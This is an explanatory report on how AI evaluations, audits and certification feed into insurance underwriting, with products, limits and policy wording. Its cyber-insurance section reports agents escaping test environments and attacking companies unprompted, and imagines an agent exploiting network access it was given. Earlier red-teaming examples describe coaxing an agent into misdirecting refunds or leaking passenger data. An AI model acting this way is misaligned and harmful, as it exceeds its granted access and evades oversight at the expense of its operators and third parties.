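# How AI evaluations, audits and certification standards feed into insurance underwriting

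## How insurers price a risk, and why AI is difficult to price

AI insurance covers losses caused by AI systems. A company's system might delete a database, for example, or a customer might act on the system's bad advice and demand compensation. Many ordinary business policies still cover such losses without mentioning AI, which insurers call silent coverage. A growing number of insurers are adding exclusions for these losses. There is also a small market in policies that name AI risks and charge for them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) lists Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL among the sellers.

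Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a customer, on what terms and at what price. Insurers normally start from what similar customers have cost them, but AI has almost no such record, so some have turned to other evidence. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and underwriters at the British insurer Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched in July 2025 planning to supply a safety standard, audits and liability insurance together, as Goldman reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025). AIUC focuses on AI agents, which are systems that plan and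 take actions through tools with limited human approval, such as placing orders, moving money or changing software.

### Who does what

The customer, called the policyholder once it has bought a policy, usually starts with a broker, who collects quotes and advises on the policy's wording. The carrier is the insurance company that pays claims and bears the loss. A managing general agent (MGA) often works between the broker and the carrier, designing, pricing and selling policies on the carrier's behalf, usually for commission and without bearing most of the loss. Carriers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, which lets them write larger policies and survive a year of very high claims.

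A startup selling an AI customer-service agent might buy its policy through a broker from a managing general agent (MGA), with two carriers and a reinsurer supplying the capital to pay claims. The person who judges whether the AI is safe may work for a firm that loses little if the judgement is wrong.

Specialist risks often go to Lloyd's of London, which is a marketplace of insurers, not an insurance company. Its members supply capital and form syndicates, which accept the risks. A syndicate is not a legal entity. Lloyd's explains that members form it for one calendar year and may re-form it for the next. It also says that a separate company, the managing agent, runs the syndicate and employs its underwriters. Several syndicates can share one risk. Business reaches them through brokers and coverholders. Coverholders do the same job as MGAs, according to the trade publication Carrier Management,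 and Lloyd's counts more than 4,000 local ones worldwide.

### Premium, limit and expected loss

The premium is the price of the policy, normally for a year. The limit is the most the policy will pay, typically for all the year's claims together, and many policies set lower limits for particular kinds of loss. The deductible is the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurer pays anything. With a deductible of $25,000 and a limit of $1 million, the insurer pays $275,000 on a $300,000 loss. On a $3 million loss, it pays no more than $1 million and the customer pays the rest.

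Carriers judge their results by the loss ratio, which is claims paid plus reserves, divided by premiums earned. Reserves are money the carrier sets aside for claims it expects to pay. A carrier that earns $10 million in premiums and pays or reserves $6 million for claims has a loss ratio of 60%. Commissions, salaries, reinsurance and profit come out of the remaining $4 million.

To set a premium, an underwriter first estimates the expected loss, the average yearly cost of the risk:

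expected loss = frequency × severity

Frequency is how often losses happen, and severity is how much each one costs. An agent with a 2% chance each year of causing a single $1 million loss has an expected annual loss of $20,000. An agent that causes 20 losses a year of $1,000 each has the same expected loss. A carrier aiming for a 60% loss ratio would start from a premium of about $33,000 for either agent.

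The carrier would probably charge more for the first agent, because it is much harder to insure. Suppose the carrier has 1,000 customers, all with the same kind of agent, and their losses are independent. Its average yearly bill is $20 million for either kind. The bill would typically differ from that average by about $4.4 million (one standard deviation) with the rare large losses, but by only about $0.14 million with the frequent small ones. The carrier must hold capital against bad years, and capital costs money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, that cover becomes more expensive if rare and very large losses come to dominate, even if the expected loss stays the same. Its many co-authors include people from insurers, universities and AI developers, but the lead author works for AIUC, which has a commercial interest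 in the insurance methods the paper recommends.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

A carrier that can estimate its customers' average loss will still misprice individual customers if their risks differ and it cannot see how. For example, one vendor of AI agents might have an expected loss of $50,000 a year and another $150,000. If the carrier cannot tell them apart, it charges each $100,000, which covers their combined expected loss (leaving expenses aside).

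The safer vendor now has to pay $100,000, twice its expected loss. It might have paid $60,000 for insurance, but at this price it prefers to carry the risk itself. That leaves the carrier with only the riskier vendor, which pays $100,000 and claims $150,000 on average, for a loss ratio of 150%. If the carrier raises the price to $150,000, the riskier vendor pays its expected loss and the safer one remains uninsured. In a market with many vendors this can happen repeatedly, as each price rise drives out the safest of those who remain.

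Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to buy more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. The economists George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the theory in the 1970s. There are hints of it in a survey published in October 2025 by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, which covered 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already suffered a serious AI incident, tended to report more interest in cover. This is weak evidence of adverse selection, because heavy users have more to insure in any case. Insurers can also ask about usage and charge for it, whereas the harm from adverse selection comes from differences they cannot observe.

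Moral hazard occurs when customers take less care after buying insurance because someone else will pay for their losses. Say the safer vendor does buy a policy, at $50,000, and has been spending $30,000 a year on staff who check its agent's riskier actions. If it drops the checks, its expected loss rises by $100,000, to $150,000. An uninsured vendor would bear that whole increase, so the saving wouldn't be worthwhile. But if the vendor is insured, it keeps the $30,000 and the carrier pays most of the extra loss, at least until renewal. A 2004 study of traffic deaths by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers.

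Deductibles help because the customer bears part of each loss. An insurer can also write conditions into the policy. The Geneva Association suggests mandatory model audits, third-party certification, reporting duties and restrictions on use. These conditions all depend on someone being able to check what the customer is doing.

### Why past claims are a poor guide to AI agents

In older lines such as car insurance, insurers can learn a good deal about their customers from decades of claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on pricing the risk of AI agents, starts from the premise that no systematic claims history exists for them. It uses records of cyber losses, software failures and AI incidents to gauge how much a failure might cost, but not how often failures happen.

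In 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for the Lloyd's market, also had no claims or underwriting data on AI to analyse, so it asked its members for their opinions. It received 144 responses across 65 hypothetical loss scenarios and reported on the four scenarios with the most responses, none of which had more than 19. Many respondents said the questions were hard to answer because insurers are remote from their customers' use of AI and collect little information about it.

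Lawsuits are easier to count than insured claims. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 in the United States involving generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with growth of 137% in the final year, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). But these counts don't measure insurers' losses, because a lawsuit may fail, settle for a secret sum, or concern a defendant with no relevant policy. The suits also offer little data on deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use, which are among the businesses that most need their AI risks priced. Deployers barely feature in a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits described in Sellers's *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (2026).

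The costs of AI incidents are as hard to estimate as their number. Few costs are known even within a single class of incident, and Trout and colleagues point out that public incident databases rarely if ever give a dollar figure. CSIS compares the CAD 812 that Air Canada lost when its chatbot invented a refund policy with a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic, and concludes that any premium based on an average is a guess. This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because a sensible underwriter would put those two losses in different classes.

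More claims will come, but late. A policy from 2026 might cover an incident in 2027 that the parties settle in 2029, by which time the customer will probably have replaced the model more than once. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. They also report an analysis by AIUC in which incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, while the worst incidents grew more serious, from invented refund policies to wrongful-death suits. If both trends are real, an insurer relying on old claims would overestimate how often agents fail and underestimate what a failure can cost. The evidence for the decline in frequency is weak. It covers three years and mostly consumer products, and Trout and colleagues consider it too noisy for strong conclusions.

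Agents also differ so much that an insurer can learn little about one customer's risk from another's claims. A coding agent at a startup can delete a codebase, while a voice agent that gives the public financial advice can lead to regulatory action. Even two voice agents doing the same job can carry very different risks if only one has good output filters and a person to take over difficult calls. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books and other texts from several companies' models. Results varied widely even though the models were similar in ability and age, apparently because the companies had built different safeguards. An industry-wide average would not show these differences.

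The Geneva Association expects that, in the medium term, losses from generative AI will become frequent enough to estimate. It assessed the technology against a checklist that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982, which insurers have since applied to cyber attacks, terrorism and pandemics. Generative AI did worst on the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what the customer knows and what the insurer knows. A longer claims record would help insurers estimate the average loss, but it would do much less to close the gap in knowledge, because the customer will still know more about its own system than the insurer does unless somebody inspects it.

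### Evidence that can stand in for claims

Different ways of inspecting an AI system produce different kinds of information. Suppose an airline wants to insure an AI agent that answers passengers' questions and issues refunds.

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, for example on factual accuracy or following instructions, that gives comparable scores for different models. The airline could look up the score of the model its agent runs on, but every other company using that model would find the same score, whatever safeguards it had added. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for initially sorting applicants and following trends, but less useful for pricing a particular deployment.

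A performance evaluation measures how often this particular agent fails under the conditions it is likely to face. Testers might give it 2,000 typical refund requests and find that it wrongly approves 12 of them, or 0.6%. If the airline handles 100,000 requests a year and a wrong refund costs $150, the expected loss is $90,000. An underwriter can work with that figure, but with only 12 failures observed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1%, which puts the expected loss between roughly $47,000 and $157,000. That range is about as wide as the gap between the safer and the riskier vendor in the earlier example. Testing 2,000 ordinary requests would also probably not reveal a failure that happens once in a million requests.

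In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail to find out how severe its failures can be. They might pose as passengers and try to talk the agent into sending refunds to a stranger's account or revealing someone else's passport number. If they succeed, the insurer knows that a severe loss is possible but not how often to expect one, because the testers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble. A failed attempt is reassuring only in proportion to the testers' skill, time and access.

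A governance audit examines the organisation that runs the agent. The auditor would want to know who at the airline may change the agent's instructions, whether anyone reviews its logs, when the agent must hand over to a person and what staff do after an incident. Insurers have traditionally relied on questionnaires for this information, but customers often fill them in wrongly, through misunderstanding or on purpose, whereas an auditor can ask for proof. However, an agent may perform badly even if the procedures around it are good, and an audit of procedures alone would not reveal this.

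Certification is a statement by a recognised body that a system or organisation met a published standard at a given time. It can be based on an audit, technical tests or both, so its usefulness to an underwriter depends on what the standard required. It also reduces a lot of information to a pass. Trout and colleagues give the example of two certified agents that could share a model and safeguards but carry very different risks, because one trades for a brokerage and the other summarises documents inside a law firm. They want underwriters to use the test data behind the certificate as well. In a pricing formula, performance evaluations would help estimate how often losses occur, and red teaming would help estimate how severe they are.

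Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, compares this to car insurance, Goldman reported. Drivers pay less for a car with airbags and anti-lock brakes, and Kvist thinks agents that pass an audit could get better terms too. How much better depends on how accurate the tests are. With a perfect test, the carrier could charge the two vendors $50,000 and $150,000, and the riskier one would save $100,000 a year by becoming as safe as the other. Now suppose that the two kinds of vendor are equally common and the test classifies 80% of each correctly. Vendors that pass have an average expected loss of $70,000, and those that fail have one of $130,000. If the carrier charges these amounts, a risky vendor that makes itself safe raises its chance of passing from 20% to 80% and lowers its average premium from $118,000 to $82,000. The same safety work now saves it $36,000 a year instead of $100,000, before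 it pays for the work and the test.

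## The AI warranties and liability policies now on sale

Insurers sell two main kinds of AI cover. A performance warranty is an insurer-backed promise to pay if an AI system falls below a stated level of performance. A liability policy pays when somebody outside the company claims that the system harmed them. A company might want both for the same system, because they cover different losses.

### What triggers a payment

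Suppose the airline in the earlier example buys its refund agent from a software vendor. The agent handles 25,000 requests a quarter, and each wrong refund costs the airline $150. The vendor guarantees that the agent will wrongly approve no more than 1% of requests in any quarter, and an insurer agrees to reimburse the vendor for any payouts under the guarantee.

One quarter, the airline changes its fare rules, and the agent then wrongly approves 3% of requests, or 750. The guarantee allowed for 250. The vendor pays the airline $75,000 for the other 500 and recovers the money from the insurer. The airline doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless to receive this payment, but it bears the $37,500 cost of the first 250 itself.

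The two sides may still argue about the error rate. Checking all 25,000 of the agent's decisions would be expensive. If they check a random sample of 1,000 and find 30 errors, the true rate probably lies between about 2.1% and 4.2%, so the payment could be anything from $41,000 to $120,000. A sensible warranty specifies in advance the sample size, who does the checking and what counts as an error.

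Suppose the airline also has a liability policy, with a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. The agent tells a tour operator that it is holding 180 seats on a flight, but no booking exists. The tour operator has to buy seats elsewhere at the last minute and sues. Eighteen months later the airline settles for $220,000, after spending $80,000 on lawyers. If the policy covers legal costs as well as the settlement, the insurer pays $275,000. Before paying, it might dispute whether the airline was legally responsible for what the agent told the tour operator, or whether an exclusion applies.

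The liability policy would not have covered the excessive refunds, because passengers don't sue an airline for refunding them too much. The performance cover would not have paid for the false booking, because a single error hardly changes a quarterly error rate. Munich Re, the German reinsurer that has sold this kind of performance cover the longest, says it suits frequent, low-severity losses.

Test results are also easier to use in pricing a warranty than a liability policy. Testers measure the same error rate that triggers the warranty payment, so the underwriter mainly has to judge whether the test conditions resemble real use. To price a liability policy, the underwriter must also estimate how many errors will harm somebody, how many of those people will claim, and how much each claim will cost to defend and settle. A test of the agent provides little information on the last two.

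Another reason for vendors to buy warranty insurance is that their existing policies may not cover performance guarantees. Many vendors carry technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers claims that their product or service failed a customer, but these policies can exclude liabilities that the vendor took on by contract, such as a performance guarantee. Armilla, a Toronto company that sells AI insurance, advises buyers to ask their broker in writing whether such an exclusion leaves their guarantees uninsured. The question is reasonable, though Armilla could gain business if the answer is yes.

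### Performance warranties

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018 and now sells the cover as aiSure. According to Munich Re's *aiSure* page, vendors can insure the guarantees they give customers, companies that use AI can insure their own financial losses, and both can insure their liabilities. An aiSure policy can therefore be a warranty, a liability policy or a mixture.

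Munich Re has backed some very demanding guarantees. On the podcast Data Science Conversations, it described guarantees of 100% accuracy for a system that finds faults in solar panels and 99.9% performance for one that prevents credit card fraud, as well as compensation if a system misjudges the health of an electric car's battery. A system with a 100% guarantee may still fail, but any failure can lead to a payment. All three tasks have answers that someone can eventually check. An auditor can also check some of the work of an airline's AI customer-service agent, for example by comparing a refund with the airline's rules, but it would be much harder to agree on an error rate for the agent's general advice to passengers.

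Before offering cover, Munich Re assesses the system, starting with how the customer developed the model. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the quality of the model and the stability of its performance then determine the premium. If the guarantee is set at 97%, a model that scores 99% every month is a better risk than one that averages 99% but sometimes drops to 90%. Munich Re considers any type of model insurable, including generative AI.

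Since February 2026, vendors have also been able to buy aiSure cover through Mosaic, a specialist insurer based in Bermuda. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) gives the initial capacity as up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic underwrites and sells the policies, and Munich Re's team supplies the technical expertise. *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* (Souter, 2026) reports that the cover applies when a model misses defined performance thresholds, and that the customer need not allege negligence.

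This policy is meant to complement a vendor's existing insurance. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* lists outages, data breaches and negligent deployment as matters for the vendor's cyber and E&O policies. If the refund agent went offline for two days, the performance policy would therefore not cover the airline's losses. Negligent deployment is more awkward because it could revive the argument about fault that a warranty is supposed to avoid. An insurer might say the agent failed only because somebody connected it to an outdated fare table.

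Armilla has sold warranties too. It designed an AI product warranty and an AI liability policy while in Lloyd's accelerator programme for startups. Chaucer, a specialty insurer that operates at Lloyd's, worked with Armilla first on a warranty-style product and then on the liability policy, according to InsurTech Analyst's *Chaucer and Armilla AI launch pioneering AI liability insurance*.

The rest of the market may move the same way. Trout and colleagues describe warranties as narrower than other AI cover and expect them to make up a shrinking share of it. AIUC, the lead author's employer, sells cover for harm caused by agents, so this forecast favours its own product. The forecast is still plausible, because an accuracy guarantee wouldn't cover the losses that worry companies most, such as a lawsuit over dangerous advice. If it is right, the market will grow mostly where the connection between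 a test score and a claim is weakest.

### Liability policies

Armilla began selling its liability policy in April 2025 as a coverholder at Lloyd's. Armilla names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex among the underwriters. At launch, the policy was for customers in the United States and covered claims worldwide. Insurance Journal (2025) listed hallucinations (false or misleading outputs), model drift (performance that worsens over time) and other departures from expected behaviour among the insured causes. The policy also pays for legal defence.

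In January 2026 Armilla raised the limit to $25 million per organisation and widened the cover for generative AI and autonomous agents. Armilla (2026) describes the new scope as "all risks", which in insurance normally means that a policy covers every cause of loss it doesn't exclude, so its breadth depends on the exclusions. AgentInsured, an anonymous website about insurance for AI agents, reports in *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* that Armilla will not insure medical diagnosis or mental health applications. The same page reports that Armilla evaluates systems technically before offering cover, which is consistent with its earlier business of testing and auditing AI models.

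An AI policy can overlap with the customer's cyber insurance, and the two insurers may then each argue that the other should pay. Chaucer and Armilla try to prevent this with a package called Vanguard AI. Suppose the customer is an airline that uses an AI agent. Chaucer's cyber policy would cover the theft of passport numbers by hackers from the airline's systems, and Armilla's policy would cover a costly mistake by the agent that involved no cyber event. The AI policy has its own $25 million limit, so AI claims don't reduce the money available for cyber losses.

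Some cases would look like both an attack and a model error, such as a stranger talking the agent into revealing a passenger's details. Chaucer says that the package has predefined rules for allocating losses that span cyber incidents, technology failures and AI behaviour. Those rules should spare the customer a dispute between two insurers.

Testudo, another startup that went through the Lloyd's accelerator, had launched a policy for liabilities from generative AI by February 2026. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive, told Ross (2026) of S&P Global that Testudo can quote a price within an hour, using "high-level factors" such as which company supplies the customer's base model, what the customer uses it for and what kind of business it is. Testudo also scans records of US lawsuits to see where liability is arising, and uses what it finds to help customers reduce their risk.

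This method has some weaknesses. Lawsuits offer little information about deployers, as the earlier study of 249 suits found. Two airlines that use the same model for the same job could also receive similar quotes even if only one of them has good safeguards, which can lead to adverse selection. But testing takes time and money, and a small customer's premiums may not justify it. For example, a $15,000 test is hard to justify for a policy that costs $10,000 a year, even if it would greatly improve the pricing.

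Ross says Lloyd's backs Testudo but doesn't name the syndicates that would pay its claims or give a limit. AgentInsured, an anonymous website, puts the limit at $9.25 million. The website is a weak source, but its figure is close to the low end of the $9 million to $50 million range that the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) gives for AI cover in *AI*.

Munich Re's subsidiary HSB also sells small and medium-sized companies liability insurance against lawsuits over their use of AI, according to Reinsurance News' *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*. Other insurers add AI cover to their existing policies through endorsements, which are amendments to a policy. Trout and colleagues cite endorsements to cyber policies from Coalition and AXA XL, and note that such cover often has a sub-limit. For example, a $10 million cyber policy might cover only $500,000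 of AI losses.

Buyers of these policies should check how they treat faults in the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. They count hallucinations among these failures, but hallucinations are also one of the main risks that sellers advertise as covered. A policy could cover false answers caused by the customer's own settings and exclude those caused by the foundation model. Trout and colleagues concede that telling these apart is often impossible without proper technical logs, so a customer with poor logs could have trouble proving that its claim is covered.

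### AIUC and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC has gone furthest in making a test a requirement for insurance. The company was founded in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a page by Emergence, one of its investors. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and go-to-market hire. His two co-founders are Brandon Wang, who previously founded a consumer underwriting business, and Rajiv Dattani, a former McKinsey partner who worked with insurers. Dattani was also chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that has evaluated OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release.

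AIUC announced a $15 million seed round on July 23, 2025. Goldman reported that Nat Friedman led it through the investment firm NFDG, and that Emergence, Terrain and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann also invested. Friedman had been looking for an AI insurance startup for a couple of years. As GitHub's chief executive, he had launched Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found that customers were wary of its intellectual property risks.

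AIUC appears to have raised more money since then. In *AIUC $40m*, Neely (2026) wrote in September that the company had raised $40 million, citing an interview with Kvist on the Latent Space podcast. *This Week in AI*, on the blog of the software company NerdHeadz, gave the same figure. Both accounts are second-hand, so the amount is unconfirmed. Neely doesn't name the investors or say whether the $40 million includes the original $15 million.

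AIUC's best-known customer is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and a platform for building voice agents. ElevenLabs (2026) announced on February 11 that it was the first company to go live with insurance based on AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, called it the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent, which is doubtful because Armilla had announced expanded cover for autonomous agents three weeks earlier.

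To qualify, ElevenLabs had to obtain AIUC-1 certification, which includes more than 5,000 adversarial simulations modelled on documented AI failures. ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment", but it doesn't report how many tests the agents failed.

The tests average about 417 per category. Even if the agents had passed all 417 in some category, they could still fail up to about 0.7% of similar attacks (at 95% confidence). That result would help an underwriter compare ElevenLabs with a vendor whose agents failed 10%, but it would be much less useful for estimating yearly losses, because the underwriter would also need to know how often real callers try such attacks and how much a successful one costs.

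ElevenLabs names no carrier, limit or exclusions in its announcement of the policy, and the only specific loss it mentions is an agent giving a customer incorrect information. According to TBPN Digest, the policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leakage, and traditional insurers back it. Goldman had mentioned similar cases at AIUC's launch, such as a sales agent that exposes personal information or a financial assistant that misquotes tax rules.

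It is also unclear whose losses the policy covers. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents, which customers build for their own purposes. A customer can have its own agent certified. ElevenLabs says the platform's safeguards take such an agent up to 75% of the way to certification, and that one company with a voice agent for property inquiries finished the process in four weeks. This suggests that customers who want insurance need their own certificate. If the airline built its refund agent on the platform without having it certified, it could not assume from the announcement that ElevenLabs' policy would pay for the agent's mistakes.

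### Limits, sales and claims

The table sets out the main terms that are publicly known. The limits are the highest on offer, and most customers probably buy less.

| Product | On sale | Who bears the loss | Highest known limit | Assessment before cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Since 2018 | Munich Re | $15 million through Mosaic | Review of the model's development, quality and stability |
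| Armilla's liability policy | Since April 2025 | Lloyd's underwriters including Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex | $25 million | Technical evaluation, according to AgentInsured |
| Testudo's liability policy | By February 2026 | Insurers at Lloyd's, not named | $9.25 million, according to AgentInsured | High-level facts about the model, its use and the business |
| AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs | Since February 2026 | Not named | Not published; AIUC advertises up to $50 million in general | AIUC-1 certification |

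The $50 million figure is weakly supported. Trout and colleagues give it as the current maximum for standalone AI policies, citing the websites of AIUC and Munich Re and a trade-press article about Armilla. Armilla's published limit is half that. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, from the time of AIUC's launch, attributes the figure to AIUC and says the company described its backers only as "the world's most trusted insurers". AIUC told Goldman at the time that it couldn't yet name them. The reported maximum therefore seems to rest on one seller's statement about insurers it hadn't identified. A buyer needs the carrier's name to judge whether it could pay a $50 million claim.

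Even the full amount would be small for a large company. According to Neely, AIUC claims in its pitch that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage, which is four times the highest advertised limit. Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times higher than today's, and they describe the current products as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. Large companies usually get around such limits by stacking policies from different insurers, with each policy starting to pay when the one below it runs out. This arrangement, called a tower, is difficult to build when so few insurers sell the cover.

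More sellers are arriving. AgentInsured counted at least twelve carriers or programmes in April 2026, including insurers that had only extended an existing product. In October, *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026) profiled Harbor, a startup founded by Daniel Elechiguerra and three Stanford classmates, which plans to insure AI agents. Large carriers are also entering neighbouring markets. In November, Tokio Marine HCC and the British broker Adrian Flux launched home insurance for humanoid robots that covers theft, damage, liability and malfunctions, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026).

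Demand may grow as other insurers exclude AI from ordinary policies. Trout and colleagues report that Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects "repurchase demand" from companies that want the lost cover back. Kvist goes much further, forecasting a $500 billion market by 2030, larger than the market for cyber insurance. If that figure means yearly premiums, it would take 500,000 customers each paying $1 million a year.

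In their announcements, sellers don't disclose how many policies they have sold, what premiums they have collected or whether they have paid any claims, so it is hard to say how far the market has to go. Munich Re's record since 2018 would be especially valuable because it could show whether models that did well in its assessments led to fewer payouts. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report their AI business separately, including the number of policies, premiums and loss ratios. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state regulators, already collects similar figures for cyber insurance.

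## What insurers ask about AI governance in existing policies

Few companies that use AI seem to have bought one of these specialist policies. When their AI causes a loss, most will claim on the professional, management or cyber insurance they already have. Trout and colleagues believe that such policies carry the vast majority of the risk from AI agents as silent coverage, which nobody has priced. In Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity insurers unable to price for genAI exposure*, Ed Ambrose, who runs UK professional indemnity insurance at RSA, also calls generative AI an unpriced exposure. Insurers have started asking customers how they govern AI, and some are excluding AI risks from cover.

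### Professional liability

Professional liability insurance pays when a client claims that bad advice or faulty work caused a loss. British insurers call it professional indemnity, and the technology E&O policies that software vendors buy are one version of it. Professional liability is the most natural fit for false answers from an AI system. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide for corporate buyers, lists it as the likely first policy to respond when an AI system gives a customer wrong instructions, or when a model's performance drifts and customers lose money.

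The insurer might still argue that the AI's output was not a "professional service", or that the client didn't rely on it. According to *Does my business insurance cover AI errors* (2026), from the anonymous website Insure Your Agent, no court has yet decided whether a standalone AI agent's output counts as a professional service.

A law firm's coverage for AI errors may depend on human review. A commentator quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* expects policies to pay when lawyers use AI as a tool and check its work. If no lawyer was involved, a carrier might say that the firm hadn't provided a legal service. But a firm that reviews AI output before passing it on also takes responsibility for it, as Testudo points out in Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. Review makes errors less likely,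 but the law firm and its insurer, rather than the AI vendor, then have to pay for any that remain.

### Directors and officers

Directors and officers (D&O) insurance pays when shareholders, regulators or others pursue a company's leaders over how they ran it. It wouldn't cover an airline's mistaken refunds, but it might pay if the airline had told investors that its AI agent handled 90% of requests without staff, the true figure was 50%, and shareholders sued when the share price fell. Exaggerating what a company does with AI is known as "AI washing".

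Chubb also lists regulators' investigations into AI governance and claims that directors failed to oversee AI properly. Cover for an investigation can depend on whether it counts as a "claim" under the policy. For this kind of insurance, an AI agent's error rate matters less than what the board knew, how it responded and what it told investors.

### Cyber insurance after the agent incidents of 2026

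Cyber insurance pays the costs of data breaches, ransomware and system outages. It would probably pay if an employee pasted confidential records into a public AI tool, or if an attacker used prompt injection, which means feeding an AI system instructions that make it misbehave, for example by revealing customers' details. At Lloyd's, cyber clauses often apply to AI without naming it. Many of the Lloyd's Market Association's model clauses apply to any "computer system". That term includes software, and the association treats AI as a kind of software.

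These policies fit less well when an agent does damage with access that its owner gave it. For example, a company might let an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent could exploit one of them, move through the network and expose private data. There would be no conventional hacker, and there might be no unauthorised access at the start. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction. The incidents caused no reported damage, but Claims Journal reported in August that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies.

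Most cyber insurers have so far clarified how their existing wording applies to AI instead of adding exclusions. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, said losses still fall within a cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some executives said insurers were discussing narrower exclusions, including one for costly decisions by an AI agent working as designed. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) suggests such a loss may look more like an operational or professional one.

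An airline could have cyber, professional liability and crime insurance and still bear the whole loss from an AI agent's mistake. Suppose an agent that sets fares sells 2,000 seats for $20 each instead of $220, losing the airline $400,000. Nobody broke into the airline's systems, so the cyber insurer may refuse to pay. No customer has a complaint, so professional liability insurance doesn't apply. Crime insurance covers fraud, and Chubb notes that many crime policies exclude pure error.

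### The questions on application forms

Insurance application forms still contain few questions about AI. Marsh's *2026 Solicitors Proposal Form*, which English law firms use to apply for professional indemnity insurance, has several pages of questions about property work. Its risk management section has one yes-or-no question about AI, with a request for brief details. A form from the US insurer Philadelphia Indemnity has two questions about AI, according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. Applicants must estimate how much of their revenue comes from AI and state whether they use generative AI to produce original content. The form does not meaningfully define either term, so a company could struggle to decide whether its spam filter counts as AI.

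Underwriters often ask questions that are not on the form. In Insurance Business' *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, a specialist interviewed about the US market says many underwriters already ask law firms supplementary questions about AI. The owner of an English law firm told the Law Gazette, the solicitors' trade paper, that they were astonished by the number of AI questions at renewal.

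Accounts differ on how much insurers ask for. *The AI Insurance Application Playbook* (Sneider, 2026) says that carriers no longer accept customers' word and demand screenshots, logs and proof of tested controls. Marc Rowson, of the insurance broker Lockton, told the Law Gazette that insurers were still gathering information, and that their main question was whether a firm had a risk policy at all. Sneider's account is probably exaggerated, at least for English law firms, because Rowson deals with insurers directly and Marsh's form fits his description.

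Most of the longer lists of questions are advice. *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, is written for insurers. Chubb's guide has questions for customers to ask their insurers, which give some idea of what will matter at renewal. The table shows examples on the main subjects.

| Subject | Question | Where it appears |
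|---|---|---|
| Written policy | "Do you have a policy regarding AI and in particular Generative AI?" | Marsh's form |
| Revenue from AI | Percentage from "artificial intelligence software/services" | Philadelphia Indemnity's form, quoted by Law360 |
| Inventory of systems | "Where is AI being implemented within your business?" | Browne Jacobson's advice to insurers |
| Human review | "is there always a human reviewer for important decisions or work product?" | Browne Jacobson's advice to insurers |
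| Vendor contracts | "What are the liability provisions in your contracts with your suppliers of AI software?" | Browne Jacobson's advice to insurers |
| Agent permissions | "Does it recommend actions or execute them?" | Trout and colleagues' advice to insurers |
| Board oversight | "what board-level governance evidence will improve terms?" | Chubb's advice to customers |
| Public claims about AI | Whether the insurer expects "specific AI-related disclosures in risk factors" | Chubb's advice to customers |

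The question about vendor contracts matters because an insurer that pays a claim often tries to recover the money from whoever caused the loss. Most AI vendors heavily limit their liability, so there may be little to recover. Browne Jacobson warns that professional indemnity policies commonly exclude losses where the policyholder has signed away the right to recover them. A firm could therefore lose cover by accepting an AI vendor's standard terms, unless the insurer amends the policy.

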